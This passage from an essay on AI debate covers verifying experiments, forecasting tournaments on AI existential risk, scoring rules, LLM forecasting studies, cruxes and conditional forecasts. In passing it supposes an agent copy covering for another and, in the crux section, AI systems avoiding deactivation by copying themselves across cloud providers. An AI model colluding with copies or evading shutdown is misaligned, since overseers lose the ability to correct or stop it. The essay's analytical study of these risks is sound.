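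If staff rerun the agent's own program, they confirm the reported output but repeat any mistake in the program. Writing a new program from the paper's description would test more but take more work. Another copy of the agent might make the same mistakes in a new program, or might cover for the first copy.

### When nobody can run the test

Repeating a random sample of a paper's experiments saves little if one experiment accounts for most of the cost. Suppose a paper contains 199 small tests and one large training run that took 90% of the budget. A one-in-ten sample will usually leave out the training run, and repeating that run would nearly double the cost of the research. Staff may have to repeat a smaller version instead, and the debaters can then disagree about whether it is a fair substitute.

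Some experiments take too long. If the question is whether a drug causes harm after ten years, a second trial takes another ten, and doctors have to decide whether to prescribe the drug in the meantime. Debaters can suggest faster measurements, such as changes in the blood after six months, but these help only if someone knows how well they predict the harm. Other experiments would be unethical, such as infecting a city to see whether cases cluster around its market.

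A pandemic also starts only once. Researchers can repeat the genetic analysis of old samples and study how similar viruses spread among animals, but they cannot take a sample from an animal that is no longer there. A new search may still find old evidence, such as a stored blood sample or a laboratory notebook. Debaters could help by saying before the search what each possible finding would imply.

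An experiment can also go as planned and leave the dispute open. If another team repeated the Cogitate experiment and got the same readings, supporters of workspace theory could still say that people had stopped attending to the pictures. Researchers could test this by having people press a button when the picture disappears, but the rivals would then have to agree on whether pressing the button changes what they want to measure. In disputes about distant risks from AI, even people who agree on what they would need to observe may have to wait many years to observe it.

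## Forecasts argued by people and by language models

People who argue about distant risks cannot yet observe the outcome that would settle the argument. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tested how much eight weeks of discussion would reduce disagreement between people with opposite views on whether AI threatens humanity. Researchers have since run tests with language models, mostly on questions that can be answered within months, so they can compare the forecasts with what happened.

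### Eight weeks of discussion about AI risk

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, subject experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity. For a follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people whose views on AI were far apart. The 11 sceptics were two subject experts and nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

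The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides work together to find out why they disagree, with no judge or winner.

The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table shows each group's median estimate.

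| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25 to 20 per cent may have had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of those six said that policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news.

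### How much evidence would close the gap

The two medians are easier to compare as odds. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 per cent means odds of about 1 to 832. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To move from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would therefore need evidence that is

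832 ÷ 4 = 208

times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Eight independent facts would be enough if each were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, because 2⁸ is 256. At the start of the project the medians differed by a factor of 333, which is a little over eight doublings. Eight weeks of discussion and news removed less than one of them.

An argument can also be evidence, but it is often weak. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a skilled advocate has a 90 per cent chance of finding a convincing case for catastrophe if the danger is real, and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. Hearing a convincing case then multiplies the sceptic's odds that the danger is real by only 1.5. The sceptic would need 14 independent arguments of that strength to reach a probability of 20 per cent, and arguments about the same subject are rarely independent.

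### Why the two groups stayed apart

The institute found moderate evidence against the explanation that the participants didn't listen to each other. Most people put in many hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

A better-supported explanation is that the groups disagreed about events too far in the future to observe. The questions they examined about the years up to 2030 explained little of their disagreement about 2100. The groups differed more over how long AI will take to far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

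Part of the gap also came from how the question defined the outcome and what deadline it set. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. Someone can expect AI to take control from humanity and still think extinction unlikely, so a question about extinction alone can make two people seem further apart than they are.

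The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A superforecaster who has seen many dramatic predictions fail may have good reason to distrust such arguments. But a pattern learned from experience is hard to defend in a debate, like the forecaster's feeling that it will rain.

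Social influences may also have mattered. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of important new information, though they might also want to agree with their peers. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, which may have excluded the people most easily persuaded by arguments.

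The project had 22 participants and no comparison group that only followed the news, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for AI debate because better debaters could clear up a misunderstanding or expose a contradiction, but they could not supply observations from the 2040s.

### Scoring a forecast when the answer arrives

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Alice says next Friday's flight to Bali has a 90 per cent chance of leaving on time, and Bob says 60 per cent. The last column of the table shows their average scores over many such flights if 80 per cent leave on time.

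| Forecast | Score if on time | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Bob, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| True rate, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The true rate gets the best average. In general, if an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first part, which comes from chance. The second part is zero only when q equals p, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used to reward their judges.

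One flight is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If it leaves late, Bob scores better than Alice, although her forecast was closer to the true rate. Their average scores differ by 0.03, while the difference on a single flight has a standard deviation of 0.24. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 250 flights. A forecast about the year 2100 can be checked only once, so even a person who lived to see the result could learn little from it about who forecasts better.

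Developers could train debaters by rewarding them for improving the judge's forecast, scored once the outcome is known. Suppose the judge starts at 50 per cent and moves to 70 after Alice's argument. If the event happens, the judge's Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09, and Alice's reward is the difference, 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens to 0.49 and she loses 0.24. She gains on average only if the event's true probability is above 60 per cent, and she does best by moving the judge to the probability she believes. A debater who is rewarded for winning has a reason to push the judge as far as she can toward her side.

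Developers can avoid a long wait for outcomes by testing models on past events that happened after the models' training data end. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past events to train and grade forecasting agents, and reports tests on 230 events held back from training. Such tests risk leaking information from after the forecast date to the model.

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, found such a leak when they tried a commercial search engine. On a simulated 30 January, an agent searched for favourites in an Olympic ski race and got a page dated 9 January that already listed the medallists from 8 February. The researchers switched to a fixed archive of news articles and let agents read only those published up to the simulated date.

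### Whether models forecast better after a debate

A fair test of debate should compare it with an average of several forecasts, because averaging helps even when the forecasters never talk. If two models give 60 and 80 per cent to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast of 70 per cent scores a better 0.09. The averaged forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score, and it scores better whenever they disagree. On 1,610 questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that an average of ten forecasts did substantially better than a single one, which scored 0.1182.

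Three studies compare discussion with independent forecasts on questions that had already been resolved. They used either models that did not know the answers or evidence from before the outcome. No judge in these studies rewards a side for winning, so they test the exchange of reasons and criticism but not the full debate game.

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) used 100 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on future events. Three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 either answered separately or read and criticised each other's answers. The tools and basic instructions stayed the same, and web search was off.

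Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Models in groups of three made forecasts, read each other's reasons once and revised their forecasts. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one model.

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 30 documents on each of 375 Polymarket questions. They compared a single forecast with an ordinary debate in which every model had the same documents.

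The table gives each study's scores. Log loss is a logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score, but the two cannot be compared with each other.

| Study | Score | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | Brier | 0.159 (average of three) | 0.170 |
| Li and colleagues | Brier | 0.201 (single forecast) | 0.202 |
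| Schneider and Schramm, different models | Log loss | 0.501 (median of three) | 0.481 |
| Schneider and Schramm, copies of one model | Log loss | 0.525 (median of three) | 0.545 |

Discussion helped only the group of different models, and only a little. Their log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the right answer from 60.6 to 61.8 per cent. The improvement was statistically significant, but Schneider and Schramm ran four such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. Copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, which would explain why discussion didn't help them.

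The result from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov is too uncertain to show that debate does harm. They estimate that confirming a difference as small as the one between debate and averaging would take roughly 1,900 to 2,500 questions. Debate also cost more than twice as much per question. The models could look up past market prices, and the market scored 0.152, so the models would have done slightly better by copying its price.

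Li and colleagues got better results when each model had some documents that the others could not see. The models made a forecast, read one another's reasons and forecast again. Their forecasts scored 0.178, compared with 0.211 when they exchanged only their probabilities (lower is better). A third round worsened the score to 0.196, and the researchers think the models were drifting towards agreement after sharing most of their information.

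It makes sense that people or models with different evidence have more to tell each other, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the headline score suggests. The same method scored 0.193 when every model saw all the documents. With private documents, the main model averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Most of the apparent advantage could therefore come from one lucky run.

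### Forecasting the World Cup and a simulated spring

For *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) collected forecasts of 2026 football World Cup results in advance. Three small models from different companies predicted the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches, then exchanged short messages and tried to agree on a probability. The researchers compared the average answer of four such trios of models with the average of 12 independent forecasts.

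The groups' forecasts were more accurate on 31 of the 44 events, and their overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's. This is a good result for models given only the teams' names and no recent news. However, the market's favourite won 35 of the 44 times, so anyone who usually backed strong teams would have done fairly well. Google's model, working alone, also beat the groups. Nobody could have known in advance that it would be the best model, since it was the weakest of the three at two other tasks in the study.

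Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues distinguish their method from debate because the models cooperated and nobody judged between opposing sides. Their result supports discussion between different models more than it supports competition.

In *FutureSim*, agents forecast 330 events from January to March 2026, proposing the possible answers themselves, while news articles arrived one simulated day at a time. In a small additional experiment, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 forecast the same questions and could see the group's average prediction but not each other's reasons. Their score rewarded them for doing better than their peers, so an agent had nothing to gain by copying the average. Their forecasts converged anyway, while those of agents working alone diverged.

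The three agents also seemed slightly more accurate than agents that worked alone. Goel and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and postponed further tests because of the cost. The advantage appeared before the agents had seen the group's average, so the exchange cannot have caused it. Telling the agents that they were competing may have made them try harder.

Fresh evidence mattered more. GPT-5.5, the best agent in the main test, gave the right answer the highest probability on 24.8 per cent of the questions when it could search new articles every day, and on 17.9 per cent when no new articles arrived. In another test, it forecast each question one day before the answer was due. It was about twice as accurate when it searched repeatedly, basing each query on what it had already found, as when it searched once for the question's title.

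Schneider and Schramm gave their models short summaries of what Metaculus forecasters had written about each question, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The summaries may have left out the useful details. A debate about a forecast is therefore likely to help most when someone has found relevant information that the others lack.

### How models compare with the best human forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, a system from the company Cassi AI led the AI entrants and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms and markets. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically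 indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Language models improved faster than the Forecasting Research Institute had projected. When superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave November 2026 as the most likely date for parity.

The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. The institute estimates how they would have done on newer questions by adjusting for difficulty, and these estimates become less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human standard stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same limitation.

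Metaculus compared a team of leading AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in early 2026. The AI team scored −1.25 against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). Its score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI program.

Matching superforecasters is also different from beating a market. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, found that 442 entrants had scored worse than this price by August 2026. No entrant had reliably beaten it after a correction for the 527 forecasters tested. An entrant can therefore score well on these questions by submitting the price with very little change.

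These rankings do not show how much debate contributes. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. Any of these steps could account for its success. The rankings also come from questions that have already resolved, so they are only weak evidence that a system would make good forecasts about 2100.

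### Cruxes that resolve sooner

If a question will not resolve for decades, debaters can look for an earlier event that would change their minds. In the adversarial collaboration, the crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether ARC Evals, now called METR, would find certain abilities to act autonomously in AI systems by 2030. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

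A crux can also be too vague to settle anything. One condition was that AI systems could avoid being deactivated outside a controlled environment. A system might be able to do this by renting computers from several cloud companies and copying itself to all of them, or it might also have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Two people could both accept the crux and still disagree in 2030 about whether the condition had been met.

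Even a clear and informative crux may not lead people to agree. In the institute's example, both sides think a crux has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The table shows how each side would change its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

| | Before | If the crux happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 2.8 | 29.3 |

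If the crux happens, the two nearly agree. But there is an 80 per cent chance that they end up further apart, and the average gap remains 24 points. The average gap stays the same whenever both sides give the crux the same probability and the concerned participant's estimate stays higher either way. For them to expect their views to converge, they normally have to disagree about how likely the crux is, so that the outcome surprises one of them more than the other.

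AI models are not yet good at finding cruxes in advance. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models which questions their forecasts would disagree about. They then compared many finished forecasts of each event to find the actual disagreements. The study covered 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 forecasts each, and 59 college basketball games, with nine each. The predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than they would have after random shuffling.

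Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, a model suggested that the crux might be whether free throws would be decisive. Its finished forecasts differed on, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Anyone can look that up, so it would make a good leaf claim. Reading one finished forecast revealed more of the cruxes than asking in advance, but still missed many. To find out what a debate should focus on, a developer may therefore need to generate several forecasts and compare them.

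A disagreement between forecasts may still have little to do with what will happen. *CruxBench* (2026) measures how far a prediction market's price moves when a crux resolves. Market prices are a reasonable standard because they were more accurate on the test questions than the best model's own forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.116 compared with 0.195 (lower is better). Reber and colleagues report that the strongest model's cruxes scored 0.016 bits, while randomly chosen times scored 0.007. A score of 0.016 bits corresponds to a price move from 50 to about 57 per cent, and 0.007 to a move from 50 to 55 per cent.

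The comparison with random times is necessary because prices also move for other reasons. If a company publishes its accounts on the day a rival goes bankrupt, the price change does not show which news caused it. Applying the method to a catastrophe in 2100 also requires a market whose price reflects careful thought about the distant future.

### Conditional forecasts and consistency checks

The percentages in the table above are conditional forecasts, or estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. Like predictions written down before an experiment, they are hard to explain away afterwards. If the crux happens and the sceptic's estimate stays at 1 per cent, the concerned participant can point out that the sceptic promised to raise it to 3.37 per cent.

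Only one branch of a conditional forecast can come true. If the crux doesn't happen, nobody will learn whether 6.2 per cent was a sensible estimate for a world in which it did. Whichever branch comes true, the answer about 2100 is still unknown. A conditional forecast is also easy to mistake for a prediction about cause and effect. For example, strict AI laws might be a sign of greater danger without causing it, because governments would probably pass them after a serious accident. A forecaster might therefore give catastrophe a higher probability if such laws pass.

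Debaters can check without waiting whether somebody's forecasts fit together. The overall probability must equal the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each branch. For the concerned participant, this gives

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A forecaster who gives an event a 25 per cent chance overall, but 6 per cent if the crux happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't, has made a mistake, because the overall chance must lie between 6 and 20 per cent. Likewise, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be higher than the chance of one by 2100.

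Debate is well suited to finding such contradictions, since the judge needs only the debaters' own statements and some arithmetic. An opponent can ask for forecasts of related events and look for two that conflict. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent can each be part of a consistent set. A forecaster can also remove a contradiction by changing the more accurate of the two numbers.

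### Markets and scores that do not wait for an outcome

A bet that pays out after human extinction is worthless to the winner. To put a market price on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, people could instead trade a contract that pays $1 at the end of that year if no catastrophe has happened. If money otherwise earns 4 per cent a year, a dollar in 74 years is worth about 5.5 cents now. At the groups' final medians, the contract would be worth 5.5 cents to a sceptic and 4.4 cents to a concerned participant. Two people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 160 would therefore disagree by only about a cent on what the contract is worth today.

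A market could pay traders earlier, based on its own price in five years or on the opinion of a future panel of experts. It would then measure what traders expect people to believe in five years. This is useful if new evidence moves beliefs towards the truth, but if a mistake becomes fashionable instead, traders make money by predicting its spread.

Peer scoring has a similar weakness. In its simplest form, each forecaster scores higher the closer their answer is to another forecaster's. Suppose Alice believes the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent but expects Bob to say 1 per cent. She scores best by saying 1 per cent too, and the judge never learns what she thinks. If she expects to be paired with somebody who agrees with her, she can say 20 per cent and score well, even if they are both wrong.

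More elaborate schemes reward answers that are more common than people predicted. Under suitable assumptions, forecasters who expect everyone else to be honest can then do well by being honest too. But honest forecasters can all make the same error, and forecasters may still be able to coordinate on answers that reveal nothing.

The peer score in *FutureSim* avoids this problem because it compares each agent's accuracy on real outcomes with the other agents' average. The three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 converged even under that rule, and a score based only on agreement would have rewarded them for converging.
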